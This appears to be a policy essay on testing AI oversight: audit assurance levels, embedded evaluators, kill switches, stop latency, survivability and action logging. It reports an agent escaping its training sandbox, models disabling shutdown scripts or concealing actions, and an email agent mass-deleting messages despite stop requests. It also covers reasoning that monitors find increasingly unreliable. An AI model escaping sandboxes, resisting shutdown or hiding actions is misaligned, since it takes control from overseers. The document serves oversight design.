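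Auditors at AAL-3 would check even more of the company's systems and procedures themselves, so their conclusions could depend on few of the company's own statements. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4. Neither level is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

Like the assurance levels in the Common Criteria, AALs measure how much an auditor has checked, so a company could receive an AAL-2 report concluding that its safeguards are poor. The levels also don't indicate how long a conclusion remains valid. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change, because an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks. A customer would therefore need to know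 the level, the verdict and whether the verdict is still valid.

The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and would gain from demand for them. This is a reason for caution about the recommendation to expand auditing quickly, but much less so about the levels themselves, because they make it easier to see how little some audits establish.

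### What happened when New York required audits

Since 5 July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to obtain independent bias audits of automated hiring tools (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*). An audit must be less than a year old when the employer uses the tool. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool, and notify candidates in advance.

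The central figure in the summary is the *impact ratio*, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the most selected group. If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.15 ÷ 0.20, or 0.75. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a very low one and still comply, although the ratio might help someone suing under anti-discrimination law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that the law also leaves much to the auditor, including what access and evidence to ask for and how to interpret the results.

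For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% had posted an audit. The researchers could not say how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool is exempt, doesn't have to publish anything. They called this situation "null compliance".

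The exemption depends on whether a tool is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring, but the city council did not define "substantially assist". The city's consumer and worker protection department later defined the whole phrase narrowly. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters also read each CV can decide that the score counts for no more than the recruiters' own impression, and nobody outside the company can check how much weight they gave it.

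The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The department mostly waited for complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the state auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

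The audits are technically simple, since dividing one selection rate by another requires no access to a model's weights. The law failed mainly in establishing who had to be audited. A city could fix this by requiring every large employer to publish a declaration of whether it uses such a tool and, if it claims an exemption, the reason. An employer that published no declaration would then fail the requirement, and an inspector could check any stated reason against the company's hiring records.

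### Evaluators inside the companies

AI developers have recently started to let outside evaluators work on their premises. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

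METR had been working at Anthropic since August to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which nobody could determine by querying Claude. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

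METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers go faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. So METR could audit the claim about the speed of research, but its readers can't and have to rely on METR's judgement. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

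OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that they will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
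- METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is training by reward.
- Transluce agreed to a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, starting in early December.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

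*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. It is the role furthest from an audit, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI improve its models.

The terms of an assessment matter as much as its tasks because they determine what the assessor can publish. According to Apollo Research's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally,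 but can't publish results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx says interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to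 speak to employees not on the approved list.

The critics are right that this is not what Altman promised. Whether the access is enough depends on the claim being checked. Transluce's access to test designs, transcripts and raw chains of thought may well be enough to judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are any good, but it would not be enough to judge whether managers heed bad results, because the evidence for that is largely in messages and conversations.

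### Audits under laws and standards

All these arrangements are voluntary, and the companies can end them. By contrast, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, and their value will depend heavily on whether auditors only check that a developer followed its written procedures or also test whether its safeguards work.

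Companies can already have their procedures audited against an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI *management system*, the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work on AI. The organisation has to assess risks, consider the effects of its systems on people, carry out internal audits and correct what goes wrong. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors.

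Neither standard sets a minimum performance for a model. An auditor could correctly certify a company that assessed the risk of its chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, recorded the risk, assigned someone to manage it and scheduled a review, even if the chatbot still gave such advice in one in fifty conversations. The certificate would support a claim about how the company is run, so a hospital choosing a chatbot would need a separate test of its answers.

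### Confidentiality and security

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Anthropic says some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and other details, such as those about training and computing power, are commercially sensitive. Evaluators can also become targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. An evaluator that held copies of several companies' model weights would be a much more attractive target.

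This is a good reason not to hand over copies, but a weak reason to refuse access, because evaluators can work on the company's premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues also suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or using AI to summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. A summary supports a lower level of assurance than the original documents would, because the auditor has to trust whoever built and ran the summarising system.

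Redaction involves a different compromise, because the auditor has seen the evidence and only the public has not. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have the right to disclose that a redaction affected their conclusions, which seems to be the least that a credible arrangement needs. Without that right, readers couldn't tell whether a report had lost its most important pages. A regulator could go further and require the company to show the unredacted report to a public authority. OpenAI's board committee will see everything Transluce finds, but the committee is part of the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

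### Who pays and who can say no

Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. When it announced this arrangement, Anthropic also said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. When a company can choose its auditor, it has a reason to pick a lenient one, and an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient.

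An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the company for access, which the company can withdraw. METR took no money from Anthropic for its assessment, although it did accept free use of the company's models, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing and some equipment and workspace. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped its work on an earlier exercise covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

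*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw.

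Gyges argues persuasively that comparing METR's staff to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks is misleading, because METR can't compel Anthropic to produce a document or delay a release. But the conclusion that METR therefore provides no meaningful check seems too strong. METR told the public that Anthropic's risk report did not support its own conclusion, and later that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment. An evaluator under Anthropic's control would probably have kept quiet about both.

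Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also want an oversight body, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Companies still pay their financial auditors under that system, so it limits the conflict of interest without removing it. A law could make auditors more independent by charging every large developer a fee, having a public body choose the auditor, and making the agreed access a legal duty. A company then couldn't punish an auditor for an unwelcome finding by ending the contract or withdrawing access.

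## Supervisability and survivability

A supervisor has to act while an AI system is still running. In September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, reached the public internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timings from the company's incident report. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

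OpenAI's staff knew about the problem within a quarter of an hour, yet the agent kept running for more than two hours. A test of supervisability therefore has to check four things separately:

- what the supervisor can see
- who has the authority to intervene
- how long an intervention takes
- whether it works

Survivability can conflict with supervisability. A chatbot that runs on one computer is easy to stop, but a single accident could end the service. Running copies in five data centres would let it survive a fire in any one of them, but would also make it harder to switch off.

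### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

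Article 14 sets no time limit for a halt, but it requires oversight in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A stop button that takes an hour to work might be adequate for a system that sorts job applications overnight, but useless for one that manages road traffic. Each system also needs its own definition of "safe state". The application sorter can halt at any point, but traffic signals that go dark at a busy junction are dangerous, so their safe state might be a fixed timetable.

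For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, the article requires at least two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. A tester can sample a few hundred matches and check that each has two confirmations. If the second confirmation usually comes two seconds after the first, the second person is probably approving matches without checking them.

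That would be a case of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which Article 14 also mentions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. A clerk who approves 400 of an agent's payments in an eight-hour day has an average of at most 72 seconds for each. If the clerk never rejects one, the override rate can't distinguish an excellent agent from a clerk who has stopped checking. A tester can find out which is true by planting 20 wrong payments and counting how many the clerk catches.

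IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything large numbers of agents do. It describes four levels of human involvement, from reviewing every action to observing, and recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps. When people only observe, supervision depends almost entirely on the alarm and the stop mechanism.

### Who can order a stop

A bill before the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give this authority to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies with the most powerful systems would have to remain able to shut those systems down. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. Officials could intervene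 in a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarises as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend.

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, so the department would often hear about one far too late to make the first intervention, which would fall to the company's own staff or an automatic system. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. But that breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model, so the department might have had no power to stop it.

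A rival Senate bill would leave the switch with the companies. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. A tester would need to know all three before starting. Stan reports that in September 2026 California's governor signed an order directing officials to work towards a kill switch for frontier models and to test it regularly. Regular tests would have a good chance of exposing an automatic stop that fails, as OpenAI's did.

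### How long a stop takes

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, a limit that a tester could check with a stopwatch. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking afresh at every request. OpenAI wants to make the halt immediate.

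The system covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services run on a different architecture, so the 35-second figure can't be used to estimate how quickly the company could withdraw ChatGPT.

The 35 seconds begin when someone, or a monitoring system, decides to intervene. In the September incident, if the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately decided to intervene, a 35-second halt would have stopped the agent about 15 and a half minutes after its first successful query. That is far better than two hours and 42 minutes, but almost all of those 15 and a half minutes would have been spent noticing the problem and responding to it. A regulator who wants timely intervention would have to set separate limits for detection, decision and halt, or one limit for the whole sequence.

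The end of the measurement also needs a definition. Cutting off a model's output does not by itself end a program that an agent has already started or recall an email it has sent. An agent that makes ten requests a second could make another 350 in 35 seconds. For an agent that handles payments, a better criterion might be that no new payment leaves the bank more than 35 seconds after the order to stop.

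One successful drill is weak evidence. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of halts meet the limit, a company needs 299 randomly chosen drills without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 5%. The drills should include busy periods and broken network connections, since a stop mechanism is most likely to be needed when other things are going wrong. They should also use the models that the company wants to control. TC260 treats the reported cases of models disabling a shutdown script as a challenge to *interruptibility*, the ability to stop a system while it is working.

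### What a supervisor can see

Being able to stop a system quickly is of little use if nobody notices the problem. Many monitoring systems read a model's chain of thought. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what frontier models do, and that other methods can't yet fully replace it.

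*Loss of Oversight*, an earlier report from the institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, non-governmental organisations and universities. It divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident. Less informative reasoning makes all three harder, but it probably hurts monitoring most, because investigators have time to collect other evidence.

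A rule that a provider must "monitor the model's reasoning" is a process criterion, and a provider could still meet it even if the monitoring caught fewer and fewer violations. An outcome criterion would set a minimum share of staged violations that the monitor must flag within, say, one minute. The result would apply only to the model tested, so each new model would need a new test.

The criterion also needs a limit on false alarms. If a company runs a million harmless tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff get 1,000 false alerts a day. Ten people working eight-hour shifts would have less than five minutes for each, and they might start dismissing real ones. Supervisors can compensate for poor visibility by restricting what an agent can do. For example, an agent that can only read a customer database can't delete it, even if staff miss a warning.

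### Survivability and its measures

The concept of survivability comes from network security. In *Survivable Network Systems* (1997), Ellison and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University assumed that no defence keeps out every attacker. They defined a survivable system as one that fulfils its mission in a timely manner even under attack, though any particular component can fail.

Ellison and colleagues identified four abilities that a survivable system needs. It has to *resist* attacks, for example through access controls. Its operators have to *recognise* an attack and assess the damage. They have to *recover*, which means keeping essential services going during the attack and restoring the rest afterwards. They also have to *adapt*, so that the same attack does less damage next time.

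Whether a shutdown counts as a failure depends on the circumstances. Ellison and colleagues gave the example of a financial system that shuts down for 12 hours. It can reasonably be said to have fulfilled its mission if a hurricane has caused widespread power cuts and the system protects its data and resumes essential services afterwards, but it has failed if it shuts down for that long on an ordinary day.

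To turn survivability into a test, someone has to choose the conditions and fill in four blanks. Suppose an ambulance service uses AI to transcribe emergency calls and suggest how urgent they are:

- **Essential services:** taking down the address and ranking the call. The monthly statistics can wait.
- **Lowest acceptable performance:** 98% of addresses correct, each within ten seconds.
- **Recovery time:** two minutes. Engineers call this the *recovery time objective*.
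- **Tolerable data loss:** the last minute of call records. Engineers call this the *recovery point objective*. A nightly backup would not meet it, because a failure just before the next backup could wipe out almost 24 hours of records.

A tester can then switch off the main data centre during an exercise, with extra staff standing by, and measure how long recovery takes and how many records are missing. An availability figure is a poor substitute because 99.9% availability allows almost nine hours of downtime a year, which could be 500 interruptions of about a minute each or a single long outage.

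The backup model also needs testing. An operator may keep a smaller, cheaper model for emergencies, and it may refuse fewer dangerous requests or make more mistakes than the main one. If only the main model has passed the safety tests, an attacker can weaken the safeguards by forcing the operator to switch models. The minimum standard for acceptable performance should therefore cover the safeguards too.

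AI rules mostly set no figures for recovery. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. GB/T 45654-2025 asks providers for backups and a recovery strategy. A provider could comply with either text in good faith and still need a week to recover. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, comes closer to a testable criterion because it requires firms to set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function. Firms choose the numbers, but a supervisor can then hold them to those numbers.

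### When a system built to keep running has to stop

TC260 lists interrupted computing tasks among the risks to AI infrastructure and also wants AI to remain under human control at all times. An operator can find it hard to satisfy both. Suppose the ambulance service's AI runs in three data centres, and software automatically restarts any copy that fails. A supervisor notices that the AI is confusing two streets with similar names and orders it to stop. If the restart software detects only that a copy has stopped responding, it will start another. The experts Stan cites see the same difficulty on a larger scale, because big models run in data centres around the world that companies designed to avoid single points of failure, and a developer may not control all of them.

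Much of this conflict disappears once the specification defines whose orders count. The operator can name the people who may stop the system, verify their identity, and record each valid order in a place that all restart software must check before it starts anything. The software can then distinguish a deliberate stop from a breakdown. It makes sense to let one authorised person stop the system but require two to restart it, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart. A tester should try a forged order as well as a real one, since an attacker who could forge orders could easily shut down the service.

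The specification also has to state which functions must continue after a stop. Stopping the AI shouldn't erase the records that investigators need, silence the alarms or disable the stop mechanism. These functions should run on separate equipment, so that neither a fire in the main data centre nor a stop order shuts them down.

| Function | During a failure or attack | After a valid stop order |
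|---|---|---|
| AI transcription and ranking | Continues at the lowest acceptable performance or better | Stops within the time limit and stays off |
| Records | Continue, with at most one minute lost | Continue, and include the order itself |
| Alarms | Continue | Continue |
| Stop mechanism | Continues to accept orders | Blocks restarts until two authorised people lift the order |
| Answering emergency calls | Continues | Continues, with staff doing the AI's work |

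The last row follows from Ellison and colleagues' emphasis on the mission. The ambulance service's mission is to send help, which it can still do after stopping the AI if its staff can take over. But they may be out of practice, and IMDA warns that business continuity can suffer when employees lose skills because agents do their work. The ambulance service could switch the AI off for an hour every month and measure how quickly its staff handle calls.

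The operator still has to decide what happens if the stop mechanism itself fails. OpenAI built Control Room to stop model output in that case, which for a research job mainly wastes time and computing power. An ambulance service that did the same could lose its AI during a major accident because of a fault in a system that callers never use. It might instead let the AI run for another five minutes while staff take over, but nobody could reliably stop the AI during that time. A specification can state which of the two risks the operator has accepted and for how long, but it can't remove both.

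Authorities can also disagree. If the AI Kill Switch Act became law, the US government could order an American company to shut down a model that an ambulance service in another country relies on. The order would bind the company, and the ambulance service would have no say in it. The service's own stop and restart rules wouldn't help, so it would need a substitute that the company doesn't control, such as a model on the service's own computers or enough trained staff to answer the phones.

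## Traceability of what a system did

After staff stop a faulty AI system, someone has to find out what it did, often from the records alone. This suggests testing *action traceability* by checking whether a person who was absent can reconstruct what happened, in what order, on whose authority and with which version of the system.

A company can run the test as an exercise. One team stages incidents, such as a wrong payment that an employee approved by mistake, and mixes them into ordinary work. A second team gets the logs and one day to write down what happened, and a tester compares its account with what the first team staged. If the second team correctly reconstructs all of 59 randomly chosen incidents, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the records are good enough to reconstruct at least 95% of such incidents.

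### What happened and why it happened

A log can record what a system did without explaining why. It can show that an agent opened a returns policy at 14:02:07 and ordered a payment two seconds later, but not that the policy caused the payment. TC260 lists poor explainability among the reasons why faults are hard to trace and attribute. Many questions about responsibility can still be answered without an explanation. If the log shows that an employee approved the payment, the company knows whose decision it was even if nobody can say why the model proposed it.

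Some companies also log the reasoning an agent writes out. IMDA describes Dayos, an automation company whose agent closes about 60% of its internal IT requests without an engineer. The agent records its chain of reasoning and a confidence score for each of these actions, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. In a trial by Google and Singapore government agencies, an agent that filled in applications for social assistance often included personal details it should have left out. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant, or assumed it had to include everything it was given.

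Such reasoning gives investigators useful leads, but they can't assume it shows the cause, since the UK's AI Security Institute has found that it is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Rerunning the model gives better evidence. If the log holds the exact input and somebody still has the same version of the model, an investigator can run it 100 times with the returns policy and 100 times without it. If the agent orders the payment 90 times with the policy and five times without, the policy almost certainly influenced the decision.

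### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification. They must also help the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market and the *deployer*, the organisation using it, monitor its operation.

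The article mostly lets the provider choose which events to log, except in systems that identify people at a distance. Their logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. A tester can check for those four items quickly. But the minimum covers only inputs that led to a match, so an investigator trying to find out why the system missed someone may have no image to examine.

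Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Each duty covers only logs under that party's control. A hospital may hold no logs if the system runs in the provider's cloud, and the provider may hold none if it runs on the hospital's servers. Their contract should therefore state who keeps which logs.

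A tester can check whether logs were kept for six months, but Article 12 is much less specific about what they must contain. A provider probably fails if it logs only when its system starts and stops, and probably passes if it logs every input and output. Between those extremes, the result depends on which events count as relevant to a risk.

Two standards are meant to supply the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, and is intended for use alongside a risk management system. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and is intended to support the AI Act. Both were still drafts at the end of 2025, and a company that designs its logs around a draft gains no presumption of conformity.

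Tying logs to risk management makes sense, since nobody can record everything. But two companies with similar products may then log different events because they foresaw different risks. A company that never thought of duplicate payments could have a log that meets its own plan but is useless for investigating them, so a tester would have to examine the list of risks as well as the log.

### A refund agent, one field at a time

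Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints and issue refunds. A customer returns a coffee machine 45 days after buying it. The shop allows returns for only 30 days, but the agent proposes a refund of €480, an employee approves it and the shop pays. The AI Act probably doesn't treat this agent as high-risk, so the shop has to decide for itself what to log. It needs at least seven fields, because leaving out any one of them would make some question about the refund impossible to answer.

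| Field | Entry in this case | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Approval at 14:02:05, payment order at 14:02:09 | Did the employee approve the refund before the payment or afterwards? |
| Model version | Version 7, with the shop's settings of 1 March | Which other refunds did the same version handle? |
| Instruction | The shop's rules and the customer's message, as the model received them | Did the agent break a rule or follow a bad one? |
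| Data retrieved | The order record and a returns policy page | Did the agent read the current policy or an old one? |
| Tool call | An order to the payment system for €480 | Did the agent ask for this amount, or did another program change it? |
| Approval | Employee 23, who may approve up to €500 | On whose authority did the shop pay? |
| Result | Payment accepted, with a reference number | Did the money leave the account, and only once? |

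In this case the policy page turns out to be an old one that someone forgot to delete, and it allowed 60 days. The shop removes it and the problem stops. Without the field for retrieved data, the shop would probably have blamed the model and might have spent weeks rewriting its instructions.

The instruction field of a log has to hold the text that the model received at each step, because this can differ from the user's original instruction. 崔爽's *当智能体自主行动，信任机制怎么建* (2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, describes an executive who connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, to a personal mailbox in February 2026. The executive told the agent to ask before deleting or archiving anything. During a long task, the software compressed the text that the model was working from and lost this condition. The agent began deleting emails in bulk, and several requests to stop had no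 immediate effect, so the executive had to shut down the computer. If the log had kept only the original instruction, a reviewer might conclude that the agent had disobeyed it.

"Version" also has to cover the agent's standing instructions and tools, as well as the model. The shop can change the agent's behaviour by editing those instructions or adding a tool, and IMDA warns that small modifications to a complex system can have large effects. If the log records only "version 7", nobody can tell which refunds came before an edit and which came after.

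Even with all seven fields, the records have to be linked, because the approval may be in one program, the payment in another and the conversation in a third. If the shop issues 2,000 refunds a day, an investigator can't reliably match records by time and amount, so every entry about the same refund should carry the same case number. The programs' clocks also have to agree. In the example, the approval came four seconds before the payment order, so if one clock were five seconds off, the records could show them in the opposite order.

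Ordinary software, not the model, should write the log, because a model that conceals its actions would leave out what an investigator most needs. TC260 cites industry reports of models concealing their actions.

Searching the agent's log can't reveal that an entry is missing, so a tester needs to compare it with a separate record, such as the list of payments held by the shop's bank. The tester can pick 300 refunds at random from the bank's list and look for each one in the log. If all 300 are there, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the log is missing less than about 1% of refunds. The tester should also check refunds in the log against the bank's list, because a logged refund that never reached the bank means a customer is still waiting for the money. Cryptographic methods can show whether anyone has altered the entries.

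In China, a guide for assistant agents in financial services and other settings requires, for financial services, human review of every operation involving money and end-to-end tracing of each transaction. 新华网's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026) says that Xinhua News Agency's website published the guide in June with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and others. The guide sets five levels of security, from basic protection to defence against advanced and persistent attackers. Assessors are to use penetration tests and tests of business functions as well as documents and configuration checks, so an agent could fail even if its documents are in order.

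### Which agent, and acting for whom

When a person uses conventional software, the log only needs to record the account. An agent often works through its user's account, so the log shows the same name whether the person or the agent deleted a file. Fu Shan of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, quoted by 崔爽, sees this as the underlying problem in the mailbox case. A company that can't distinguish the agent from its user can hardly give the agent narrower permissions than the user, or undo only what the agent did.

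The number of agents makes this worse. In 张雨亭's *如何管行为、管关系？* (2026), a newspaper report on a conference in Shanghai, an executive of the technology company Ant Group describes a company with 30,000 employees and 100,000 active agents. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, and tying it to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. A central system should issue and track these identities, and the records should show whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular user. A tester could pick 100 running agents at random and ask who is responsible for each. An agent assigned to someone who has left the company should count as a failure.

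Knowing which agent acted doesn't establish that it was allowed to. 虎嗅网's *AI治理正从回答转向执行* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese business site, sketches what a machine-readable grant of authority could contain. For a flight booking, it would name the user, the agent and the task, cap the budget at 5,000 yuan, permit payment but not the signing of contracts, and expire on Friday. It would also specify how many times the agent may pass the task on, and that the user can revoke the authority at any time. With such a record, an investigator can compare what the agent did with what the user allowed, which isn't possible from a log entry that reads only "authorised by user".

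The booking may involve a chain in which the user's personal agent asks a travel agent (also a program), which asks an airline's agent, which asks a payment agent. 虎嗅网 proposes that authority may shrink along the chain but never grow, so the payment agent can't spend more than the user's 5,000 yuan. IMDA is stricter and recommends that authority generally not be transferable. It also says that a user shouldn't be able to give an agent more permissions than the user has.

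A tester can easily check the rule that authority may not grow by sending a request for 5,001 yuan down the chain and confirming that some agent refuses it. The rule alone doesn't limit total spending, however. If the travel agent passes the full 5,000 yuan budget to both an airline's agent and a hotel's agent, neither has more authority than the travel agent had, but together they can spend 10,000 yuan. Someone has to keep a running total for the whole task, and the log has to include it.

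Agents' actions can also conflict. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each agent's log could look correct, and only a combined timeline would show that the shop promised a customer €480 and then refused to pay.

Chains that cross between companies are even harder to trace. IMDA notes that current authentication systems are designed for a single individual and work poorly when an agent acts for several users with different permissions or creates other agents. Each company also keeps its own records. If four companies can each find the right record 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, an investigator can reconstruct the whole chain only about 81% of the time. IMDA advises organisations to ask outside suppliers for logs of tool calls and access,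 and to restrict what the agent may do if the supplier can't provide them.

The logs should also record people's decisions about the agents. Chen Liang, a law professor quoted by 张雨亭, argues that an agent can't bear legal responsibility and that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the agent's goals, risk thresholds, training and output review, could have prevented the harm, or profited from the agent's actions. In the refund case, that could be the manager who raised the approval limit from €100 to €500. A log that records only the agent's actions would not identify that manager.

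### China's identity codes for agents

China has started to build a national system for identifying AI agents. On 8 May 2026, three government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration, issued a policy on agents. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, this was the first time China had systematically treated agents as something to govern in their own right. 虎嗅网 reports that the policy calls for work on registration platforms and digital identities, and bars agents from exceeding what their users have authorised.

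A national standard followed on 26 June. 证券时报网's *智能体互联“国标”发布* (2026) lists the standard's seven parts: overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, and how agents describe themselves, find each other, interact and use tools. The State Administration for Market Regulation presented unified identity checks and end-to-end tracing as a basis for trust between agents in different systems. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the aim is one framework for managing the identities of all AI agents.

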